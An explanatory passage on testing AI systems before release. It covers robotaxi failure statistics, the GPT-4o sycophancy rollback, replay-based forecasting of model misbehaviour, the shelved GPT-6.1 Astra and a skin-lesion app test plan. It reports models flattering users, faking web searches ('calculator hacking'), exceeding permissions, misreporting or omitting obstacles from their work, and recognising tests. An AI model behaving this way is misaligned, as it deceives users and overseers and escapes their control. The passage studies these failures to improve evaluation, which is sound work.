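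They later extended the method to look for failures that occur in one system but not another, and used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was meant to replace. This version is well suited to testing software updates. A robotaxi developer could search for the most likely scenes in which a new release passes a stopped bus but the previous release waits.

The results depend heavily on the simulator. If it used an error rate of 1 in 4,000 for the remote worker instead of 1 in 40, the second path would have a probability of 1 in 100,000, making it less likely than the sensor failure. If it left out remote workers, the search could not find that path. The simulator must also run the real driving software, because a simplified stand-in might not share its faults.

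A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, since the algorithm may have explored the wrong scenarios. A search can also keep returning versions of the same failure, or collisions that no driver could avoid, such as when a pedestrian steps out at the last moment. To exclude unavoidable collisions, the tester has to redefine failure to cover only the car's mistakes.

### When no trip has failed

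Because a search does not show how much remains unseen, testers also need estimates from random trials. Suppose a car completes n independent trips without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 10,000 trips without a failure, the bound is 0.03%, or three failures in 10,000 trips.

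Showing that a fix leaves fewer than one violation in 10,000 school-bus encounters therefore takes 30,000 encounters without a violation, or ten weeks of school at 3,000 encounters a week. If the fixed software still illegally passed one school bus in 3,000, a smaller test of 1,000 encounters would miss the problem 72% of the time.

Measuring the rate of rare, severe events takes even more data. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so showing that a fleet's rate is below one per 100 million takes about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet driving two million miles a week would need almost three years. The calculation holds only if the software stays the same throughout, but Waymo changed its software in August 2025 and again in November.

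The trials must also be independent. If a car meets 1,000 buses at only 50 stops, and always behaves the same way at a given stop, the test contains 50 independent trials and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%. Similarly, if failures in the session with seven buses depended on the model of bus, even a perfect result over hundreds of runs would leave a bound of about 35% on the share of bus models that cause trouble (3/n is too rough for n this small). That calculation also treats the seven buses as a random sample of the buses on the road.

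Someone must also notice every failure. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded violations. A test that relied on passengers' complaints would miss violations by empty robotaxis, like the one on 12 January.

### Failure types seen only once

If some trips have failed, the tester can estimate how often future trips will show a type of failure that nobody has seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, uses only the number of types seen exactly once. If N₁ is that number and n is the number of trips,

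chance that the next trip shows a new type ≈ N₁/n.

For example, if 12 types of failure each occurred once in 10,000 trips, the chance that the next trip shows a new type is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. If each of the 12 types came from a different trip, a trip removed at random would have a 12 in 10,000 chance of showing a failure type that the other 9,999 did not. The next trip is in much the same position as the one removed.

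A fleet that makes 100,000 trips a week would then have about 120 trips a week with types of failure that did not appear in the test. The estimate is rough because a count of 12 is compatible with an expected count of about 6 to 21, or a rate of 0.06% to 0.21%. It also doesn't measure severity, which for an unseen type of failure might range from a scraped bumper to a collision with a child.

N₁ also depends on how the tester defines a failure type. A car might pass a stopped school bus because its software classified the car as being in the way, or because a remote worker gave a wrong answer. These could count as two types or as one called "passes a stopped school bus". If each occurred once, counting them separately adds two to N₁, while combining them adds nothing because the combined type has occurred twice. Testers should settle the definitions before they count, and treat failures that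 need different remedies as separate types.

If no type has occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. For example, after 10,000 trips without any failure, the 3/n bound still allows a failure rate of up to 0.03%. The two calculations share most of their assumptions, namely that trips are independent, that every failure is detected, and that future trips come from the same mix of places and conditions and use the same software.

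### New cities and new software

A new city changes that mix. Suppose a car mishandles every flooded lane, and flooding affects one trip in 100,000 in a dry city and one in 500 in a wet one. A test of 10,000 trips would have about a 90% chance of including no flooded lanes in the dry city, but would include about 20 trips with flooding in the wet one. Reweighting the dry city's data towards its worst cases would not help unless the data contained at least one flood.

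Waymo's cars could slow down but fail to stop for flooded lanes on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers driving at speed through freeway construction zones. In November 2026 the company issued two more recalls, for closed freeway lanes and for intersections where police direct traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. After California barred its cars from freeways, Waymo narrowed their operating conditions by keeping them off freeways across the US while it worked on a remedy.

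A software update leaves the roads unchanged but replaces the driver. Results from the old version still help if the developer can compare the two. In any given scene, the new version fails only if the old one also fails or the two behave differently, so

failure rate of new version ≤ failure rate of old version + share of scenes where they differ.

Suppose the old version handled 30,000 recorded school-bus encounters without a violation, which bounds its violation rate at 0.01%. The developer replays these encounters in a simulator with the new version, which behaves differently in 2% of them. The bound for the new version is about 2.01% until someone reviews those 600 encounters. If reviewers find that it behaved acceptably in all of them, the bound returns to 0.01%, provided the simulator is accurate.

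This comparison uses disagreement between models to choose which scenes to examine, as with Google's retrained copies, but here the two versions differ by design. If a new release drove on where its predecessor had waited, that scene would appear among the disagreements. The replay must continue until the bus leaves, and the simulated road users must react realistically when the new version moves. The comparison will miss any scene that neither version has encountered, which is one reason to release updates to a few cars first.

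## The sycophantic GPT-4o update and behaviour nobody measured

Releasing an update to a few users first helps only if someone measures the right behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on a small number of users. Those users liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as tailoring answers to win people's approval instead of making the answers better.

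### What changed in training

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained the training in more detail. In the last stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

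Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on approval, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. Now suppose two changes each move 0.1 of the weight from the main signal to approval. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, by 0.71 to 0.69, but both together put the flattering answer ahead, by 0.72 to 0.68, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

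OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

### The checks before release

OpenAI ran four kinds of check. Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small group of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length to judge its behaviour.

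Some of these staff said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it released the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had also been used as a reward in training the update. If people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, training will produce more flattery and the test will record it as an improvement.

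The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### A known failure without a test

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before the update, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had a whole section against sycophancy. But none of this work had become part of the release process.

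A developer can find such gaps by marking every requirement in its specification that has no test. One test for sycophancy would show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and count how often the verdict is better when the plan is the user's. This is a contrastive evaluation, which compares the two verdicts, so nobody has to decide how good the plan is. With 200 plans for each version of the model, the developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of better verdicts from 10% to 20%. The same test could miss a model that fuels anger or urges impulsive decisions, so the requirement needs several tests.

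OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It planned to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

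GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, had a failure that was much harder to anticipate. It sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". Someone reading the specification might have thought to test generally for honesty about tool use, but probably not for this specific behaviour.

### Describing differences before scoring them

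A developer can look for failures it has not listed by giving the old and new versions of a model the same real conversations and asking people to compare the answers. The reviewers should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which version wrote each. They should describe the differences in their own words before scoring anything, because a score sheet covers only the qualities its designer thought of.

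If a new behaviour appears in 5% of answers, a reviewer who reads 60 pairs has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Recognising a pattern takes more reading, perhaps 200 pairs, which would contain about ten examples. Someone else can then group the reviewer's descriptions and turn a frequent one, such as "agrees with the user's plan without mentioning risks", into a rule for counting. The count has to use fresh conversations, as with any subgroup found by search. In April 2025, this could have given OpenAI a rate for each version, rather than a vague feeling, to weigh against the A/B test.

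### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI later developed a larger, automated version of this idea. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the following procedure:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
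4. Measure how often each known or newly found kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, measure the same rates in real conversations and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the procedure after the model's release. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

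| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes (at least 1.5-fold) in disallowed content. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right.

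The forecasts were closer to the actual rates than an assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but their average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that the forecasts were closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the forecasts, because assuming no change is always wrong by at least that factor in those cases. A developer also doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

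Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product. The researchers could tell because these errors largely remained when GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with a factor of 21 for calculator hacking.

The automatic search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, according to Williams and colleagues. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. They also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies and found no new kind of misbehaviour. A behaviour present in 0.003% of replies would be expected about 20 times in a sample of that size, so they concluded that no new kind was that common. This assumes that the search notices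 anything that occurs at least ten times.

Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When asked to distinguish tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for traditional evaluations. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would therefore be less likely to change its behaviour in a replay.

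### What replay leaves out

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but sycophancy was not one of them. The automatic search might find it, but the regular measurements would not track it. The closest kind was probably emotional reliance. The simulation predicted that its rate would fall slightly, but the real rate rose to about two and a half times its previous level.

The replay also covers only one reply. A flattering answer might encourage a user to go further in the next message, but the saved conversation contains what users wrote to the old model. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, though this may not hold for behaviour that develops over weeks.

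Privacy rules limit the sample further. The study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details. It excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise and software that uses OpenAI's API. For technical reasons, it also excluded conversations with file attachments. People may prefer Temporary Chats for their most personal questions, so the replay could under-represent requests for deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI said it had paid too little attention to in April 2025.

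Outside researchers don't have these records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, discuss using public conversations instead. The main study tried this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more. This is enough for a rough comparison of models, at least OpenAI's.

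Models that use tools are harder to replay, because letting an unreleased model edit live files could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using saved copies of the code and records of earlier tool calls. When a model was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of this kind, based on employees' use of its coding tool Codex. OpenAI reported that the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks.

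### Staged release with a rollback rule

A staged release can catch some of what replay misses, because users respond to the new version itself. The developer gives the new version to a random 1% of users, compares them with users of the old version, and expands the release only if the results stay within limits set in advance. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, 1% would have been about five million people. OpenAI's volunteer trials serve a different purpose, because people who choose to test new software may behave differently from everyone else.

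Suppose reviewers find that the old version endorses a risky plan in 2% of relevant conversations, and the developer decides to withdraw the new version if its rate is significantly higher. Detecting a rise to 3% with 80% probability takes about 3,800 conversations with each version. ChatGPT would generate these quickly, so the length of the test matters more than the sample size. Emotional reliance may take weeks to develop, and a two-day first stage would miss it however many people took part.

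The rule should rely on something other than the ratings used in training and state who can order a rollback. The developer should also keep the old version ready to run. OpenAI needed about a day to restore its earlier model.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some failures are too rare to appear in a replay or a small first stage. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates such risks from a much smaller test.

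Their method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. For a query x and a behaviour B, they define the elicitation probability p(x) as the chance that the model's answer shows B. A jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past the model's safeguards, might fail in every test and still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. In the 3/n bound, that prompt is only a success for the model, while the elicitation probability measures how close the model came to failing.

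The researchers convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. For the highest scores, extreme value theory suggests a roughly straight-line relation:

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment with n queries, about one query should lie in the top 1/n, so they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score:

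ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Converting ψ(n) back into a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest query.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the top 1% begins at an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the top 0.1% begins at 0.1%. Then −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, when n rises from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten, the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 2%.

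Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. If the 72% and 1.7 figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been off by a factor of more than 3,000. Many of these misses involved tiny probabilities, however, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

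The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake here. Jones and colleagues also forecast whether models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. The average error was only five percentage points, but models may behave differently in open-ended work.

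All of these forecasts require the tester to define B first, since p(x) is the probability of a particular behaviour. In most of the experiments, B was a specific harmful sentence or a telling keyword, such as "bleach" in an answer about chlorine gas. A tester who has not thought of calculator hacking cannot forecast it. The method also assumes that test queries resemble those in deployment, but people trying to break a model will change their approach.

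It would not have helped much with GPT-4o either. Sycophancy was common enough for users to notice within days, so an ordinary test on a few hundred conversations would probably have detected it.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a release because of behaviour it had already named and measured. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and meant to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, describes a model that sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

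OpenAI had a recent baseline for some of this. After its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations.

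The new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, so the decision meant forgoing an improvement that users would probably have liked. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to let a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permissions. OpenAI had chosen differently in April 2025, when it let users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts. The new release process may not fully explain the change, because public concern about OpenAI's agents was also much greater by the time of the later decision.

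Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In a safety summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company says that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, so good results on traditional evaluations are less reassuring.

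Honest reporting was one of the areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. The September reports give neither the scores nor the pass mark, so readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 is better at this or whether OpenAI released it with a weakness that the company had refused to accept in GPT-6.1 two months earlier.

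## A test plan for a skin-lesion app

A developer can avoid gaps like the one in OpenAI's release tests by planning the tests around the intended use. This plan is for a hypothetical app used by general practitioners (GPs), or family doctors. The GP photographs a suspicious skin spot with a phone, and the app returns "refer", "low risk" or "cannot assess". The GP then decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The scores, thresholds and costs in this plan are illustrative.

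The evidence on similar products is mixed. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) pooled 18 studies and found an AUC of about 0.88, but accuracy was lower on darker skin and with smartphone photographs. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026) describes a Swedish study in which GPs using a phone app detected every invasive melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* (2026), however, reports studies in which phone apps rated nearly 30% of melanomas as low risk.

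### The decision and its errors

Suppose GPs use the app on 10,000 lesions a year, of which 3% are cancers. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the app refers 270 of the 300 cancers and 2,910 of the 9,700 benign lesions. A missed melanoma can spread before anyone looks again. An unnecessary referral worries the patient and takes up a specialist's appointment. If the app refuses a photograph, the GP has to take another and, if that fails too, refer the patient.

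The developer should ask clinicians and patients how many unnecessary referrals are as bad as one missed cancer. If they say 40, the GP should refer any lesion whose cancer risk p satisfies 40p > 1 − p, which means a risk above 1/41, or about 2.4%. One extra percentage point of sensitivity catches three more cancers a year, which is worth as much as avoiding 120 unnecessary referrals. One extra point of specificity avoids 97. The two gains are worth about the same, even though a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary referral, because there are many more benign lesions than cancers.

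A single exchange rate is crude because missing a basal cell carcinoma, which usually grows slowly and rarely spreads, matters less than missing a melanoma. The developer should therefore report sensitivity for melanoma separately.

### From the camera to the referral

In *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022), Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues advise developers to define the "target population of images" before collecting test data. This population includes every image the model may receive in its intended use, even difficult ones, and the definition should state clearly where that use ends. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) describes a British skin-cancer service that excludes lesions that are ulcerated, wider than 2.3 cm,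 hidden by hair or tattoos, or on the genitals, palms or soles.

The developer can then follow a photograph from the camera to the referral and ask what could go wrong at each step.

| Step | What can fail | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GP chooses a lesion | It lies outside the intended use | The app declines at least 95% of such lesions |
| GP takes the photograph | A new angle or different light changes the answer | Two readable photographs disagree for at most 5% of lesions |
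| Other things enter the picture | Ink, a ruler or hair changes the score | Adding them lowers specificity by at most 3 points |
| App checks quality | It refuses readable photographs | It refuses at most 5% of lesions after one retake |
| Model scores the lesion | Training included few such cancers or skin tones | Sensitivity is at least 90% overall and 85% in each skin-tone group |
| App applies a threshold | The threshold suits hospital patients | Observed cancers are 0.8 to 1.25 times the number predicted among lesions scored 1–10% |
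| GP reads the answer | "Low risk" talks the GP out of a correct referral | GPs keep at least 90% of such referrals |

Each threshold should reflect the harm it allows. If the app's answer changes between photographs as often for cancers as for other lesions, the 5% limit on disagreement means that the answer for up to 15 cancers a year depends on which photograph the GP took.

### Ten candidate tests

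To rank the tests, the developer estimates three quantities for each failure: the probability that the app has it, the harm it would cause in a year, and the probability that the developer's existing tests would miss it. The developer measures harm in missed cancers, counting 40 unnecessary referrals as one missed cancer. Multiplying the three quantities gives the expected harm that the new test could expose.

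For example, if sensitivity were 15 points lower on lesions from GP practices than on those from hospital clinics, the app would miss 45 more cancers a year. With a 50% chance that this problem exists and a 60% chance that existing tests miss it, the score is 0.5 × 45 × 0.6 = 13.5. The estimate for darker skin assumes that 5% of the cancers occur in this group and that sensitivity falls by 40 points, so the app would miss six more cancers a year.

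| Test | Kind | Failure exists | Harm | Existing tests miss it | Score | Days of work | Score per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers rare in the training data | Population transfer | 50% | 15 | 80% | 6.0 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Two photographs of each lesion | Corruption | 60% | 10 | 70% | 4.2 | 6 | 0.70 |
| Rotated or brightened photographs | Corruption | 40% | 5 | 50% | 1.0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Lesions from GP practices | Population transfer | 50% | 45 | 60% | 13.5 | 30 | 0.45 |
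| Ink and rulers added or cropped out | Feature removal | 50% | 2 | 80% | 0.8 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Calibration by age and skin tone | Subgroup calibration | 50% | 12 | 60% | 3.6 | 12 | 0.30 |
| Blur and poor light | Corruption | 60% | 12 | 30% | 2.2 | 8 | 0.27 |
| Unfamiliar phones | Population transfer | 40% | 15 | 50% | 3.0 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Sensitivity on darker skin | Subgroup | 60% | 6 | 80% | 2.9 | 12 | 0.24 |
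| GPs shown wrong "low risk" answers | Use by GPs | 40% | 12 | 90% | 4.3 | 20 | 0.22 |

### Spending 100 days

Suppose the developer has 100 days of staff time. The plan reserves 15 for open-ended search and 25 for silent use in local practices, which leaves 60 for the tests in the table. The first six tests take 60 days and give the highest total score.

That choice leaves out the darker-skin test, which has a low score because few of the patients have dark skin. Yet each of those patients would face a much larger rise in risk than anyone else in the table. Ranking by total harm tends to neglect small groups, so the developer should add a rule that every group named in the requirements gets a sensitivity test, whatever its score. The darker-skin test then replaces the calibration test, which also takes 12 days, and the total score falls by only 0.7.

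The best plan depends on the estimates. If earlier results lowered the chance of a problem with GP-practice lesions from 50% to 20%, the best plan would drop the test on those lesions and the ink test, and add tests of calibration, blur and unfamiliar phones. The test on GP-practice lesions stays in the plan as long as the chance of a problem is above about 30%.

The choice of tests also depends on how long each one takes. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* (2026) describes PAD-UFES-20, a collection of lesion photographs taken with different smartphones. If the developer could use it to test unfamiliar phones in three days instead of 12, that test would replace the rotation and ink tests. The tests on rare cancers, repeated photographs and darker skin stay in the plan under all these assumptions, so they are the safest to start first.

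The scores also overlap because different tests can expose the same failures. A test with two photographs of each lesion will expose some failures caused by blur, so running it makes the blur test less valuable. The developer should re-score the remaining tests after choosing each test.

If the developer spent all 100 days on listed tests, it could also run the calibration, blur and GP tests, which have a combined score of about 10. So the reserve is worthwhile only if search and silent use can be expected to expose failures that would cause the equivalent of ten missed cancers a year. Nobody can estimate this well in advance. The case for the reserve is that a list of ten tests covers only what its writers thought of, and silent use would expose some of the problems with blur and unfamiliar phones anyway.

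### How many labels the tests need

Homeyer and colleagues recommend choosing the sample size from the width of the confidence interval the developer wants. For a 95% interval with a margin of error d around a sensitivity near p, the test set must contain about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d² cancers. Estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points therefore requires about 138 cancers.

| Selected test | Sample | Margin of error or bound |
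|---|---|---|
| Lesions from GP practices | 138 cancers and 400 benign lesions | 5 points for sensitivity, 4.5 for specificity |
| Cancers rare in training | 60 cancers | 9 points at 85% sensitivity |
| Darker skin | 100 cancers | 7 points at 85% sensitivity |
| Two photographs | 200 lesions, no diagnosis needed | 3 points at 5% disagreement |
| Rotated or brightened photographs | The same 200 lesions | 3 points at 5% disagreement |
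| Ink and rulers | 150 benign lesions | If no answers change, the true rate is below about 2% |

The GP-practice lesions are the hardest to collect, because at a prevalence of 3%, finding 138 cancers would take 4,600 consecutive lesions. The developer can save work by taking cancers from practices that already send photographs with their referrals, and photographing a random sample of benign lesions. But GPs miss some cancers and don't refer them, so the developer also has to search later cancer records for patients whom the GP reassured.

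For darker skin, the developer can start with the public image collection from *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022). It includes photographs of 48 biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin, typically taken by staff with clinic smartphones. Another 52 cancers would have to come from hospitals. The developer must not have trained the app on any of the test images.

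Biopsy matters because the usual alternative, dermatologists' diagnoses from photographs, is less accurate on dark skin. Three dermatologists, voting on each image, detected 72% of cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. A test that used their diagnoses as labels would mark the app correct whenever it made the same mistake they did.

Developers usually define skin-tone groups with the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies how skin reacts to sunlight. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025) points out that this scale does not measure skin tone. The developer could also record skin tone on a visual scale, such as the ten-shade Monk scale, and check whether the results depend on the choice of scale.

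Sensitivity has to be estimated on real photographs rather than edited ones. Homeyer and colleagues warn that artificial images rest on simplified models of real variation and would bias the estimate. Edited photographs are still suitable for contrastive tests, such as the one with rotated photographs.

### Search and silent use

For the open-ended search, two dermatologists and a GP could each spend three days reviewing the app's errors and describing what the errors have in common, before they are given a score sheet. Someone else could spend the other six days running a clustering tool on the errors and checking its most promising suggestions on new photographs.

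In the silent run, GPs at the practices that plan to use the app photograph lesions as they normally would, but don't see its answers. They might photograph 600 lesions in three months, which would be enough to measure a refusal rate of 10% to within about 2.4 percentage points. Refusals can be common. In the study by Earnshaw and colleagues, the algorithm could not assess the images of 208 of the 1,230 lesions, or 17%.

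The silent run would include only about 18 cancers, so the margin of error for sensitivity would be about 14 percentage points. Estimates for small groups would be even less precise. In the British study, for example, only four of the 1,230 lesions were from patients recorded as African.

### Checking the plan against published failures

The two-photograph test would have exposed one of the clearest published failures. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers that matched dermatologists on standard collections. For 79 lesions, staff had taken several photographs in the same session, and the classifier gave conflicting answers for 24 (30%). Rotation, flipping and changes in brightness or contrast caused errors on between 6.5% and 22% of lesions, depending on the collection.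 Training had included such edits, so a developer could easily have assumed the problem was solved. A developer could anticipate the conflicting answers without special knowledge of skin, because GPs often take a second photograph.

The plan would also have included lesions with diagnoses absent from the app's training data. Young and colleagues' classifier was trained only on melanomas and ordinary moles. When it mistook two other kinds of lesion for melanoma, its confidence was about as high as for real melanomas. In an international competition, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (the average over diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on a familiar kind of data to 58.8% on data closer to clinical practice, and *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that diagnoses absent from training were particularly difficult.

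The plan works for darker skin only because it requires a test for every named group. Daneshjou and colleagues tested three algorithms on 656 photographs. The AUCs were between 0.56 and 0.67, down from between 0.88 and 0.94 in the original tests. One algorithm detected 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin, and another detected 41% and 12%. The light-skin and dark-skin images were matched for diagnosis, age and sex, so differences in these are unlikely to explain the gaps. Gaps this large are easy to detect with samples of this size.

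The third algorithm had the highest AUC on these photographs but classified most lesions as benign, because the threshold chosen on its original data did not suit them. A test that reported only AUC would have missed this, so the developer should test the app with the threshold it will ship with.

Small samples can hide such gaps. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, Shah and Agarwal (2026) tested four consumer apps on 102 photographs from the same collection. Average sensitivity was 46.6%, too low for screening. They found no significant difference in sensitivity between skin types, but each group had only 17 cancers, so the margin of error for one app in one group was about 24 percentage points.

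Whether the plan would catch a failure to transfer between countries depends on where the developer collects the practice lesions. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested a commercial system at two skin-cancer clinics run by Australian GPs. Its sensitivity was 63.2% on 114 melanomas and its specificity was 53.7% on other lesions, compared with sensitivities of 81.6% to 97.1% and specificities of 78.8% to 88.9% in studies of the same device in Europe and America. A test on lesions from European practices might therefore have missed the weaker performance in Australia.

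Part of the difference may come from harder cases. Doctors with more than ten years' experience had already picked the Australian lesions as suspicious, and three quarters of the melanomas had not yet grown below the top layer of skin. A clinic with similar patients would still need to know that the system misses more than a third of melanomas.

The surgical-ink test is in the plan because a study had already found the problem, so its success is mostly hindsight. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 130 lesions before and after marking the skin next to them with violet ink. The ink lowered specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, which means about 41 more false alarms among 107 benign moles. AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised the scores of melanomas too. The ink test was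 one of the first to be dropped when the estimates changed.

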